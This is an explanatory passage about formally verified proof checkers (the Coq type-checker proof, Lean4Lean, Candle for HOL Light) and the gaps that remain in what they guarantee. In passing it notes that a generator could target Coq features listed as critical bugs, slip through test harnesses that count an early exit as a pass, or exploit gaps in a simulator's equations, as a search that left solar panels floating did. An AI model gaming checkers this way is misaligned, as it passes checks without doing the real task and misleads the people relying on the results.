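Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020), in *Coq Coq Correct!*, wrote a type checker for the core of Coq and used Coq to prove that it follows Coq's rules. They had to assume some properties of those rules. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a system like Coq can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The result therefore shifts trust from a large program to a theory that mathematicians have studied for decades. The verified checker leaves out modules and template polymorphism, both of which appear in Coq's list of critical bugs. A generator with that list in its pretraining text could target those features. The Lean4Lean project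 includes work toward a similar proof for Lean.

*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) went further for a simpler logic. It is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with a proof of soundness that extends down to the machine code the processor runs. The proof would rule out a compiler that translates the kernel wrongly and a kernel that skips a check. A skipped check caused the Collatz bug in Lean, which Ramana Kumar, a co-author of *Candle*, later found. The proof still assumes that HOL4, the proof assistant that checked it, is sound and that the processor behaves like its mathematical model.

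A user must also state the right theorem and run the exact program that was verified. Software outside the proof can still fail, as Lean's runtime did beneath the verified compression program. Test suites and simulators usually have no complete specification to verify against. A team could prove that a test harness reports results correctly, so that an early exit never counts as a pass, but that proof wouldn't show that the tests are sufficient. A verified physics engine would solve its equations correctly, but a generator could still exploit whatever the equations leave out, as the search for solar panels did when it left them floating.
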